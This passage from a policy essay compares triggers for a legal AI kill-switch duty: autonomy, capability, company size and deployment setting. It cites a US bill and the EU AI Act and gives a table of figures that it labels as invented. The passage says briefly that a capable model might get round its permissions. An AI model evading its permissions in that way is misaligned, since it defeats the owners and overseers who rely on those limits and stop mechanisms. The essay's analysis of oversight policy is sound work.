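People who support a duty based on autonomy can argue that a kill switch matters more when nobody checks actions beforehand. Several of the US bill's supporters cite growing autonomy as a reason for it, although the bill has other triggers. An autonomy trigger would also reward owners for keeping a person involved, but they could avoid the duty by using an operator who approves everything. Car makers had a similar reason to describe their systems as level 2 when the law treated level 3 more strictly.

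Capability is a better trigger when the danger lies in what a system could do against its owner's wishes. A model that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous even if its permissions let it do almost nothing alone, because it might get round them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act already regulates general-purpose models by capability. This doesn't bring them under Article 14's stop duty, however. Capability is hard to measure precisely, so lawmakers often use computing power as a substitute. The US bill measures computing power by its cost in dollars, so if cloud prices halve, a developer can use twice as much before the bill applies.

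A company's size is easy to check from its accounts, and large companies can best afford to build and test a switch. They also tend to have the most users, so their failures may affect more people. But a small company can also build something dangerous, and a revenue test can take a year to cover a new company. A company that launched its first model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year would not meet the US bill's revenue test until January 2028.

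A trigger based on setting tracks potential harm most closely. It would exempt the temperature robot and cover a drill near people or pipelines, whoever made it. It works less well for general-purpose software, because an agent deployed to tidy spreadsheets can end up in a hospital's network, and lawmakers can't list every place it might reach.

The best duty would probably combine triggers. For machines such as robots, lawmakers should use the setting and reach to decide whether a stop is necessary, and the grade of autonomy to decide what kind. A drill near people needs a stop at every grade, but it needs an on-board stop only when nobody can press a button. For general-purpose models, capability is a better starting point, and the duty should cover models that companies use only internally. Size might reasonably affect deadlines and paperwork, but it is a poor reason to exempt a dangerous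 system.

### Evidence for choosing a trigger

A register of accidents and near misses could show which trigger works best. For each case, investigators would record the system's autonomy, capability and setting, the size of the company, and whether a working stop would have reduced the harm. They would also need to know how many similar systems had no accidents or near misses. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI systems in use and records 40 accidents that a stop would have prevented. The figures in the table are invented.

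| Trigger | Systems covered | Preventable accidents covered | Accidents per 1,000 systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | 6,000 | 30 | 5 |
| Could injure people or do lasting damage | 2,000 | 34 | 17 |
| Large company and expensive model | 200 | 8 | 40 |

In this example, the setting is clearly a better trigger than autonomy, because it covers more of the accidents while applying to a third as many systems. The choice between setting and size is less clear. The size rule covers only eight of the 40 accidents, but it would still be the better rule if one of those eight was worse than all the other accidents combined. A register therefore has to record how bad each accident was. Even then, it will be a poor guide to catastrophes that have never happened, and lawmakers would have to rely on near misses and tests for those.

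Evidence that the duty should depend on autonomy would have to separate the effect of autonomy from that of reach, since owners may give their most autonomous machines the longest drills. A mining company could randomly assign identical robots to wait for approval or to drill without it, on the same ground and with the same stop button. If the robots that drilled without approval needed emergency stops much more often, that would favour a duty based on the grade. If the rates were similar, the approvals would be doing little to prevent emergencies, and an owner shouldn't escape the duty by adding them.

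The UK government says it will look at how companies could report near misses, which would help build such a register. The US bill's incident reports would come only from the large companies it already covers, so they couldn't show whether smaller companies need kill switches too.
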